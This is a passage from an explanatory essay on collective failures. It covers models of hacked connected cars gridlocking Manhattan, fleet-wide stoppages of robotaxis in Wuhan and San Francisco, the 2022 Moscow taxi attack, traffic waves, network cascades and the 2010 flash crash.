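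The 2019 paper's example is a two-lane road with six stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The chance of a blockage is about 60%, or 64% if the road is 1 km long. The simplified formula reproduces this when *d* is 28 metres. The probability that a given 28-metre stretch contains a stopped car is then 0.168 for one lane and 0.028 for both lanes at once. A kilometre contains about 36 such stretches, so the chance of a blockage is 1 − 0.972³⁶ = 0.64. Because the 28 metres is a fitted value, this calculation shows where the 60% comes from but does not test it.

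At six disabled cars per kilometre, a single lane has one every 167 metres and is mostly empty. A blockage is still more likely than not, because there are many places along the road where disabled cars could block every lane, even though this is unlikely at any one of them. Each extra lane makes a blockage much less likely, since it requires another disabled car close to the others. A longer road is more likely to be blocked because traffic has to get past every stretch.

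### What the simulations can be checked against

In the 2019 paper, traffic came to a complete stop in 85% of simulations, which covered a range of traffic densities and shares of disabled cars, including very high ones. That percentage depends on which settings the researchers chose, so it is not the probability that an attack would stop traffic. If they had run more simulations with few disabled cars, the figure would have been lower.

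Thomas's synopsis for the American Physical Society, *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, states that traffic halts about 15% of the time, but that is the share of runs in which traffic kept moving. The 2017 results support the higher figure for stoppages, since 89% of the data there fell on the no-flow side.

The driving rules have a firmer basis, because the team compared them with real traffic. They tracked cars in video from a California highway camera and in their own night-time footage of an interstate in Atlanta. They also used NGSIM, a federal data set that records the paths of individual vehicles on a Los Angeles freeway over fifteen minutes in June 2005. The 2-second response time is an average from these sources, though individual measurements varied widely, with a spread of 1.4 seconds either way. With that value fixed, the simulated relation between density and flow broadly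 agreed with the measured one without further tuning. In the model, flow peaked at about 30 cars per kilometre per lane.

The simulation also produced phantom jams, waves of braking that start for no visible reason and travel backwards along a busy road. Its waves moved at about 2 metres per second, slower than the 3 to 6 metres per second seen on video. This error probably matters little for a barrier of disabled cars, which forms all at once.

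The 2019 paper used the NGSIM trajectories again for a further check. Such recordings can show whether simulated cars follow, brake and spread out as real ones do, but they can't show how drivers would behave in a mass stoppage, because they don't contain one. Real drivers who find every lane closed may mount the pavement, reverse to the last junction or get out and push, but the simulated drivers can't do any of these.

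### Manhattan

A blocked street matters little if there is another way round. To study a whole city, the researchers treated Manhattan as a network of streets joined at intersections and used their formula to estimate how likely each street was to close. As more streets close, fewer detours remain, and eventually the network breaks into separate pieces. Percolation therefore occurs at two scales, first when stopped cars join into a barrier across the lanes of one road, and again when closed streets remove the last paths across the city.

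The network fragments at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, roughly 10% of what the roads can hold. In the press release, Yanni describes the result as small islands in which a driver might inch around a few blocks but could not cross town. Thomas gives the same threshold as about 30% of the cars on the road at midday, and Georgia Tech gives it as 20% of those at rush hour. These figures are consistent because the number of cars on the road changes through the day. If 13 cars are 10% of capacity, capacity is about 130 cars per kilometre per lane, and the other two percentages imply about 65 at rush hour and 43 at midday.

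A percentage alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. According to StateScoop's *Hackers could sow chaos by shutting down connected cars, researchers say*, stopping 20% of cars at 3 a.m. would strand about 2,500 cars, roughly one per kilometre, and cause only scattered jams. At rush hour, the same share would be 50,000 cars, and nobody could cross the city. The article treats the 20% as a share of connected cars, but according to the press release it is a share of all cars, so if 40% of cars were connected, half of those would have to stop.

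Serious harm would start well before the city fragmented. Georgia Tech estimates that emergency vehicles could no longer get through quickly if 10% of cars were disabled during rush hour, or 20% in intermediate daytime traffic. Total gridlock is easier to define mathematically than this threshold.

The 2019 paper also estimates the effect of stopping all the cars from one manufacturer. At rush hour, the probability of fragmentation is above 40% for a single large manufacturer and above 95% for two. Silverberg admitted to Thomas that stopping 30% of midday traffic was "a tall order", but a few companies build many of the city's cars, so an attacker would not need thousands of separate break-ins.

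Yunker expects worse results in Atlanta, Boston or Los Angeles, because a regular grid like Manhattan's offers many routes to the same place. He had not modelled those cities, but a study described in *Resilient by design* (Boeing, 2024) points the same way. It simulated floods, earthquakes and targeted attacks in more than 8,000 urban areas, with over 2.4 billion trips, and found that better-connected networks with fewer chokepoints held up better. Because the closures had a different cause, the study supports Yunker's ranking of cities but not the figure of 13 cars.

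### Random places, independent streets and no tow trucks

The researchers call their estimate an upper bound on the number of cars needed to disrupt the city. Several factors they left out would lower the estimate, but others would raise it.

The model places stopped cars at random, but real cars queue side by side at traffic lights, and vehicles from one fleet gather where the customers are. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a review of incidents involving self-driving cars, describes about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. They clustered in the travel lanes and blocked access to narrow streets. Ten cars spread evenly over the city would hardly have been noticeable. For a given number of cars, clustering makes a local blockage more likely but leaves fewer cars elsewhere, so it does not necessarily make a whole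 city easier to cut in two. According to the press release, the study does not cover an attacker who chooses locations.

The Manhattan calculation also treats each street as open or closed more or less independently of its neighbours, although blocked traffic backs up through junctions and closes streets that contain no disabled cars. Yunker said that including this effect would probably reduce the required number of disabled cars significantly, and the group later tested the idea. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, simulated traffic on grids of one-lane roads and found that blockages soon spread to neighbouring areas. After a long enough wait, even a low proportion of disabled cars caused serious gridlock. The study is convincing about the direction of the effect, but its size is harder to apply to Manhattan because a single disabled car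 can block a one-lane road, which lacks the protection of extra lanes.

So percolation describes the first minutes, and a cascade describes what comes after. Percolation theory can also be extended to ordinary congestion. AIP Publishing's *Cascading Failures in Urban Traffic Systems Tied to Hidden Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a modified version that predicts when Shanghai's road system will fail completely.

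Towing and recovery would reduce the disruption, but the model leaves them out. Nobody in it restarts a car, rolls it to the kerb or calls a tow truck. This hardly affects the immediate aftermath, which the 2019 paper sets out to describe, but it matters more with every hour. Recovery may matter more for roads than for servers, because removing one car from a barrier of two or three can reopen a street, while a defender has to remove most of a large botnet before its victim notices any relief. Most of the 50,000 stranded cars would not be part of a barrier, so crews could leave them for later. The main difficulty would be getting through stationary traffic to the cars that block streets.

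The estimate is therefore an upper bound only over a short period, and only with respect to some of what the model leaves out. Over a longer period, the outcome depends on whether queues spread faster than people can clear the cars, and neither the 2019 paper nor the follow-up simulates this.

### Could one maker's cars all stop?

The figures of 40% and 95% depend on the assumptions that every car from a manufacturer is connected and that the same attack affects all of them. The first assumption was far from true in 2019, when StateScoop counted 49 million connected cars in the United States. S&P Global later put the country's fleet at 289 million light vehicles, which would make the connected share about 17%. The group's follow-up study gives a share of almost 40%, and an October 2024 letter from the office of US Representative Debbie Dingell gives nearly 70%.

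These numbers cannot all describe the same thing, presumably because the sources define "connected" differently. Americans register about 16 million new vehicles in a good year, so even if every new car were connected, five years of sales would raise the share by less than 30 percentage points. Still, the share is clearly rising. The analyst firm Berg Insight estimates that 83% of new cars worldwide had a built-in connection in 2025 and forecasts 91% for 2030, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. The share of all cars on the road will stay lower for a long time, since Americans scrap only about 4.5% of their vehicles each year.

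The second assumption has gained some support. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* reports that in early 2026 two security researchers found flaws, since fixed, in the central systems of two manufacturers. The flaws let them unlock any of the companies' connected cars and start the engines, in several regions. A single flaw can evidently expose a maker's whole connected fleet, but the researchers did not show that they could stop a moving car.

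That difference also affects which threats the traffic model covers. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) argues that remote control of a moving car is much harder than headlines suggest, and that the more realistic danger is a disabled fleet, such as police cars or buses that will not start. Such an attack could do great damage, and it would pass the test for a collective attack if a city lost all its ambulances at once. But the Manhattan figures apply only to cars that stop while driving, because a car that will not start is usually parked and does not block a traffic lane.

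A car might do that as a safety measure. Vivek and colleagues mention a proposal that a vehicle should disable itself when it detects an intrusion, and note that its proponents were considering only a single vehicle. Self-driving cars already have a similar fallback, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. When the system can no longer drive safely, it slows the car down, pulls over if it can, and stops. This is sensible for one car, but if a thousand cars detect the same problem in the same minute, the fallback may produce the barrier. An attacker who wanted this would not need to control the brakes, because the cars are designed to stop.

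Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, raised this scenario when she defended restrictions on Chinese and Russian vehicle technology, Digital Dealer reports. She said that in an extreme situation a foreign adversary could shut down many vehicles at once and block roads. She added that few cars from those countries were on American roads. Under the traffic model, that is reassuring for now, because a few stopped cars per city would be far below the threshold.

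### Twenty separate networks

The proposed remedy is to limit how many cars anyone can reach through one network. The preprint suggested ten networks that do not overlap, each serving a tenth of all vehicles, so that a breach of one would disable at most 10% of the cars. The 2019 paper uses twenty and finds that a breach of one would leave the risk of fragmentation below 10%. Twenty also looks wiser because Georgia Tech expects emergency vehicles to struggle when a tenth of rush-hour traffic is disabled, and a breach of one network in twenty would disable at most half that share.

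Vivek also suggested making sure that cars next to each other can't be hacked at the same time, since a barrier needs several stopped cars close together. This would be difficult because cars change neighbours every few seconds, but mixing the networks thoroughly within each area would partly achieve it.

The drawback of separate networks is duplication, and the preprint acknowledges that they would look inefficient as a communications standard. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for them because the benefit goes to everyone who uses the road. Engineers face the same trade-off whenever they divide a system into compartments to contain a breach.

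The calculation also depends on the networks failing independently. The preprint specifies that each should have its own security and communication protocols, which is harder to achieve than having twenty networks. If all the networks ran the same software or relied on one supplier for updates, a single flaw could let an attacker into all of them, and the full common-cause failure would return. In the 2026 case, the same two researchers got into both manufacturers' systems even though the systems were separate.

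## Fleets that stopped or were sent to one place

There is no public record of an attacker stopping thousands of cars at once, as in the Manhattan model. But fleets have jammed roads on a smaller scale, once because of an attack and several times by accident.

### Taxis sent to one Moscow avenue

On the morning of 1 September 2022, drivers for Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, received a batch of orders to the same part of western Moscow. The taxis converged on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the centre, and caused a traffic jam. Yandex confirmed that this was an attack and said, in a statement quoted by Newsweek, that "several dozen drivers" had received bulk orders to the Fili district.

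Many headlines reported hundreds of taxis. Holroyd's *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* repeats that number in its opening line, but the rest of the article mentions dozens of fake orders and videos of dozens of taxis. Boing Boing's *Hackers create a traffic nightmare by sending hundreds of Moscow taxi cabs* (2022) also switches from hundreds to dozens. Yandex had a motive to understate the number, but it was in the best position to count the orders, and neither article gives a source for the higher figure. Anyone judging by the videos would also have counted taxis that got caught in the jam.

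Reports also differ on how long the disruption lasted. Yandex told DIGIT and other outlets that the attack was over in less than an hour. Holroyd cites a Forbes report that the jam lasted more than two hours, and Boing Boing reported up to three. These figures may be compatible, because the false orders could have stopped well before the traffic cleared. A busy road has little spare capacity to clear a queue.

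The taxis had human drivers, who went where the app sent them because the orders looked like any others, so the attackers didn't need to hack the cars. They may have bypassed a safeguard in the app, since Newsweek reports that Yandex fixed a technical vulnerability. But Yandex also described the attack as an attempt to order taxis artificially, and it responded by improving its algorithm for detecting such orders.

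The episode meets the test for a collective attack because the same orders, spread over a month, would only have sent a few dozen drivers on one wasted trip each. It is unclear who was responsible. According to Holroyd, the hacktivist group Anonymous claimed the attack on Twitter, but Newsweek reported that nobody had claimed it.

### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

Apollo Go is the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. From 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan received calls about Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the road and would not move. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 were affected. The true number may be higher, because an officer quoted in The Financial News' *Over 100 Baidu Robotaxis Break Down in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers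 on Roads* (2026) was speaking only of his own jurisdiction. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, so roughly a tenth of it stopped. Nobody has explained publicly whether the other cars kept going or, if they did, why.

Some cars stopped on elevated roads and in the middle lanes of ring roads. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. About half an hour later, a recorded message attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

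One other passenger reached customer service within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article about the service's later return. Another had to call more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but videos showed vehicles running into the back of some stopped cars, and Caixin Global mentions minor collisions.

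Police announced a preliminary finding of "system failure" within hours. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. The leading explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers and each one then stopped as a precaution. The officer in the Financial News report said signals to about 100 cars had cut out at the same time. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link to the central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A July column, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states this explanation as fact but gives no source.

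The explanation is probably right, though it leaves open why the link failed. It also conflicts with The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), which says the cars did not activate an emergency protocol, because stopping after losing contact would itself be an emergency protocol.

### China's licence pause

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that China also stopped issuing licences for cars that need no human to intervene. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, but services outside Wuhan continued. Rivals Pony AI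 and WeRide said they were operating normally.

The industry-wide review ended in late June. Some cities then gradually resumed licensing, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and one of the first permits let the company Momenta run trials in Shenzhen. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that the carmaker Xpeng announced in October that it had received a licence to carry paying passengers. Apollo Go had returned to three Wuhan districts by early August. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart, mostly on quiet suburban roads, with long waits for a car in one district.

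The pause was based on the assumption that a fault at one operator was evidence about the whole industry. That was reasonable if other operators' fleets stop in the same circumstances, and something similar had already happened in San Francisco.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation of what followed. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker only sends advice and doesn't drive the car, which usually proceeds once it has the advice. With so many lights out, requests arrived faster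 than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

The remote staff faced the same problem as a website during a flash crowd. Suppose they can answer 20 requests a minute but 30 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another 15 minutes. The queue can't grow forever, because waiting cars send no new requests, but each of them may be blocking a lane. A staff large enough to handle scattered requests can therefore be too small when a single event makes many cars send requests at once.

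Waymo's account matches the other evidence about the mechanism but gives little detail about the scale. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and that delays "in some cases" added to congestion, but it didn't report how many cars stopped. In January the company still wouldn't give a number, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. If all those stops happened at dark signals, there was about one for every four crossings.

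Some later reports counted each stoppage as a separate vehicle. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that nearly 1,600 Waymos froze. But Waymo said in a filing to a state regulator that only 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The stoppages therefore average almost two per car, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

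The consequences were more serious than "contributing to congestion" suggests. SFCTA lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars hindered the emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters came across stopped cars on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The full extent of the disruption is uncertain. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, warned the regulator that San Francisco's records could not give a complete picture. At the hearing Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had per car.

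Even one car blocking one ambulance passes the test for a collective effect if the car stayed put because hundreds of others were also asking for help, since the delay then depended on their number. SFCTA doesn't say why the ambulance had to wait so long. It does record that Waymo attributed slow answers on its hotline for emergency crews to the surge in requests, and that in one case the city waited almost an hour for a response.

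### The Fourth of July

Waymo had more warning of the next large stoppage. More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks on 4 July 2026. The company had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and agreed to limit where people could hail its cars, but reports of stalled cars began more than two hours before the show, according to The Star. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens stalled in the gridlock afterwards. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the event.

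Several cars then ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. Clearing them took two hours, according to the city's emergency management department. The traffic caused by a blockage can therefore delay its removal, even when the operator has a recovery team ready.

A Waymo spokesperson told The Star that "a number of factors" had caused the problems and that its cars had contributed to congestion. That is partly fair, since a crowd of this size would have slowed traffic anyway. There is no reported sign of a server failure. The cars were in the same difficult place at the same time, which makes this a weaker example of common-cause failure than Wuhan or the power cut.

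### Stop when in doubt

Stopping when in doubt can be a risky fallback even for a single car, because a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Zhu argues that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. But when only one car fails on an ordinary street, stopping works well as long as other traffic can get round the car and help arrives soon.

Both conditions can fail when many cars stop together. The other traffic may have no free lane, and everyone is waiting for the same few people to help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if the remote service treats each car as independent. In TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), industry analysts said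 that the "safe stop" may not have allowed for how large-scale failures affect public traffic.

Records of individual cars can hide this danger. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 spends 0.1% of its time stopped because its software is uncertain. If the stops are independent, one car is stopped on average, and the chance that more than ten are stopped at a given moment is about one in a hundred million. If a shared link that is down 0.1% of the time causes all the stops, the average is still one car, but at any moment either none or all 1,000 are stopped. Each car's record looks the same in both cases, so to tell the two cases apart, a regulator needs to know when the cars stopped as well as how often.

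One remedy is to make cars ask for help less often. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its fleet information about outages so that the cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue for remote help, but cars can also proceed when they should ask for help. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Star that such cars often don't request help because they don't recognise that they are in trouble. On 4 July at least two Waymos drove over fireworks in the road, and one caught fire. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whether they wrongly proceed or wrongly stop.

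According to the July column in 凤凰网, a mandatory Chinese national standard that reached its final draft in June would require a car to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance with its own onboard system, without passing the problem to remote staff. This would remove one reason for a whole fleet to stop, but only if the onboard system does something better than halt in the lane, because a hundred cars could still do that at the same time.

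### From accidents to attacks

In the Manhattan model, about 2,500 stopped cars spread over the borough at 3 a.m. left the street network connected. Wuhan had about 100 stopped cars, and the reports describe blocked roads and long delays rather than a city cut into disconnected parts. The model would predict this, but the comparison hardly tests it. Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan covers 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily, about fifty times the size of Manhattan, and the city's ring roads and elevated highways offer fewer detours than a grid. Nobody has published a map of where the cars stopped or measured the effect on surrounding traffic.

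A fleet of fewer than 2,500 vehicles can also be dangerous. San Francisco had at most a third as many Waymos on the road in the affected area, and they still delayed an ambulance and fire crews. In Moscow, a few dozen taxis sent to the same destination jammed an avenue.

The Wuhan incident shows that cars from one fleet can stop together in large numbers, most likely through a common cause. Before that evening, it was reasonable to doubt that a commercial operator's backup systems would allow this. But the incident doesn't prove that an outsider could have got in, since a company's own engineers can break a link with a faulty update even if the system is well protected against intruders.

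The Moscow case is evidence that a hostile outsider can influence a fleet, but it was on a much smaller scale and involved human drivers, who could leave once they realised what had happened. No event on record combines an outsider's access, as in Moscow, with a mass stoppage of driverless cars, as in Wuhan. The San Francisco case shows that the trigger can also lie outside the operator's systems. Better protection for Waymo's computers would not have prevented a substation fire or the surge of requests that followed.

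Baidu has not disclosed what caused the Wuhan incident. The incident would be much stronger evidence of what an outsider could do if the cause was a single exposed component than if it was a rare combination of internal faults. FintecDaily reports that since 18 August 2026, Apollo Go's terms of service have listed hacking, along with network faults and power cuts, among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a car.

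## Disturbances that spread from machine to machine

In a cascade, most of the harm can come from machines that nobody has tampered with, whereas each taxi that jammed Kutuzovsky Prospekt had received a false order, and the stranded robotaxis in Wuhan had probably all lost the same connection. Traffic is the clearest example of a cascade, because researchers have produced the effect with real cars.

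### A jam with no obstacle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment with 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round. The drivers started evenly spaced and tried to hold a steady 30 km/h, according to the news article *An accident?* (2008). The track had no junctions or narrow stretches, and nobody changed lanes, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam then travelled backwards round the circle as cars left the front and others joined the back.

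As a rough illustration, suppose each driver slows by 10% more than the car in front did, perhaps because they notice late and brake harder. A dip of 1 km/h becomes 1.1 km/h at the next car, 1.21 at the one after that, and 6.7 km/h twenty cars back (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). If each driver slowed by 10% less than the car in front, the dip would shrink to 0.12 km/h after twenty cars. The threshold between growing and shrinking is where each driver slows by exactly as much as the car in front. Close spacing pushes traffic over this threshold because drivers have less room to slow gently, so these jams appear only above a certain density.

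A traffic wave is a better example of emergence than an overloaded server or a barrier of stopped cars, because it comes from interactions between cars. A car alone on the circle would never get stuck. One could still predict the wave by measuring how strongly a driver exaggerates the movements of the car ahead, but that measurement requires at least two cars.

### One car that calmed twenty

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment on a slightly larger circle with 21 or 22 cars. One car could control its own speed while a person steered. To keep the other drivers from smoothing out the traffic themselves, the researchers told them to drive as they would in rush hour and close any gap that opened, and a wave formed every time.

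The special car then held a steady speed close to the traffic's average and slowed down only when safety required it. A gap opened when the car ahead sped up and closed when that car braked, so the drivers behind had much less to react to. The researchers tried this with two automatic controllers and with a trained human driver. The table compares the first period in which a wave appeared with the best period under control.

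| What kept the speed steady | Variation in speed | Hard braking | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic controller, given a target speed | −81% | −99% | −43% | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −76% | −22% | +10% |
| Automatic controller that estimated the average speed itself | −55% | −74% | −28% | −3% |

Using the best period makes the results look somewhat better than they are, but the evidence for smoother driving is convincing. In the first experiment, the wave came back when the researchers set the car's target speed slightly too high, faded when they lowered it, and began to return once a person took over again. The evidence for extra capacity is weaker, because throughput fell in one of the three runs and the highest flow in the first experiment, 2,133 cars an hour, came after the controller was off.

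The rough calculation also suggests why one car was enough to stop the wave from growing. Twenty drivers who each exaggerate a disturbance by 10% multiply it by 6.7 on every lap. If the twenty-first car passes on only a tenth of the disturbance that reaches it, the factor falls to 0.67 and the wave shrinks. With forty such drivers and the same damping car, the factor would be 4.5, and the wave would still grow.

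A later test moved the idea from a circular track to a motorway. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, put a single automated vehicle in one of the four lanes of Interstate 24 near Nashville, where roadside equipment could track all the traffic. They found that the car reduced swings in speed over time and differences in speed between vehicles.

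### Compromised cruise control

A car that can calm the traffic behind it can presumably also disrupt that traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, is already common, and several groups have studied the possible effects of tampering with it. Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, cite simulations in which slight interference with one vehicle reduced traffic flow and raised energy use. The change in that car's behaviour may be subtle, and most of the harm is to the vehicles behind it, whose systems and drivers are working normally.

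*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simulated line of nine self-driving cars. The cars behind a compromised one lost time, some runs ended in collisions, and the results were worse when several cars were compromised. The study deliberately assumes a worst case in which the car's own sensors can't correct the false information. Its cars also can't change lanes or overtake, so one slow car holds up every car behind it.

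The direction of the effect in these findings is plausible, but they come from simulations and don't establish how much congestion an attacker could cause on a real road. There is reason to expect the extra congestion to be modest. Where traffic is dense enough for a tiny disturbance to grow, ordinary drivers cause such disturbances all day, so many of the jams would form anyway. On an emptier road, the disturbance fades. This reasoning doesn't apply to collisions, which ordinary traffic produces much less readily than jams.

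### When the survivors inherit the load

A traffic wave passes from each car to the one behind. An overload can spread differently, because other machines have to take on the work that one machine drops. Suppose ten servers share requests equally, each running at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 94%, and the system appears to have coped. If a second fails, the remaining eight would need to run at 106%, which is impossible, so the whole group fails.

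Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, published a model in 2002 that extends this to networks in which some members matter more than others. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic at each step, always by the shortest path. A node's load *L* is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is

*C* = (1 + α)*L*

where α is the spare capacity, so α = 0.2 means that each node can carry 20% more than its normal load. The researchers then remove one node. The traffic that used to pass through it takes new routes, which raises the load on some other nodes, perhaps far away. Any node above its capacity fails, the traffic shifts again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

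In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, with a few very busy nodes and many quiet ones, removing a random node usually did little. Removing one of the busiest cut off more than 3,000 others when every node had 20% spare capacity. In a network where every node had three links, no single removal set off a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. Large cascades therefore needed both an uneven network and the loss of a heavily loaded node.

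Random faults mostly hit lightly loaded nodes because there are so many of them. A network could survive decades of such faults and still be at risk of collapse from a single failure.

Watts's model of cascades has no equivalent of this rerouting, because its nodes respond only to their immediate neighbours. When traffic is rerouted, switching off working nodes can limit a cascade. Motter's *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* proposes doing this straight after the first failure, to some of the nodes that carry the least traffic for others. These nodes still send and receive traffic of their own, so removing them reduces the load on the rest. In one set of simulations, about 60% of the network stayed connected with this defence, compared with about 6% without it. Switching off too many nodes does more damage than the cascade would have done, and the method works only if someone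 can act in the short time before the overload spreads.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can react to one another much faster than drivers do. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The trouble began in the market for E-minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The group set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

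Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, took some of the contracts and passed them back and forth, which the regulators called "hot potato" trading. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts within seconds while increasing their holdings by only about 200. Each trade added to the volume, but hardly any of the contracts had reached a buyer who would keep them.

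A simplified calculation shows the feedback. Suppose all other business comes to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *k* times in total. The program's sales *s* then settle where *s* = 0.09(*B* + *ks*), which gives

*s* = 0.09*B*/(1 − 0.09*k*)

If each contract changes hands once, the program sells about 0.10*B* a minute. If each changes hands five times, it sells 0.16*B*, and at ten times it sells 0.90*B*. Just above eleven, the formula has no sensible answer, because every sale would generate enough volume to trigger more than one further sale. The real market was messier, but the SEC's Berman (2010) observed in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the order went through much faster than one might have anticipated.

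Meanwhile, according to Berman, standing offers to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. Roughly five minutes later, about 1,000 were left, and the price had dropped by more than 5%.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as before it. Together with slower intermediaries, these traders never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, far too small to absorb an order for 75,000. Berman also rejected the idea that the high-frequency traders had started the fall, though they sold as it went on. An inspector looking for a broken or hijacked program among them might well have found nothing wrong.

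The importance of the one large order is still debatable, and Berman acknowledged that its individual sales did not match every move in the price. US authorities later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to carry out. Researchers dispute that those orders could have caused it. Whether the episode involved an attack depends on what part his orders played, but the evidence that the programs amplified the fall holds in either case.

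### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, stopped all trading in them for five seconds. It was meant to prevent a cascade of "stop" orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger more of them. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

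The pause probably worked by interrupting the chain of reactions long enough for new buying orders to collect. The timing alone doesn't prove that it stopped the fall, because buyers might have been about to return anyway. But an end to the large seller's orders can't explain the recovery. FOW reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, and Berman said that it sold half its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. CME Group, the exchange's owner, later pointed out that the stock market had no such safeguard and kept falling after the E-mini had stopped. The company was defending its own system, but the comparison is fair.

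Individual shares fared worse, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at the start of that period. Many trading firms had their own pauses, which started at different times and under different conditions. Staff told the SEC that they cut back or stopped trading because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. That was prudent for each firm, but every withdrawal left fewer buyers and made prices more volatile, which gave the remaining firms more reason to stop. The robotaxis' "stop when in doubt" rule has the same weakness.

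Berman compared the market to a stadium, where everyone can see the field if they all stand or all sit, but the result is "a mess" if half stand and half sit. The SEC first responded with a rule that paused trading in a share for everybody if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

### A false tweet

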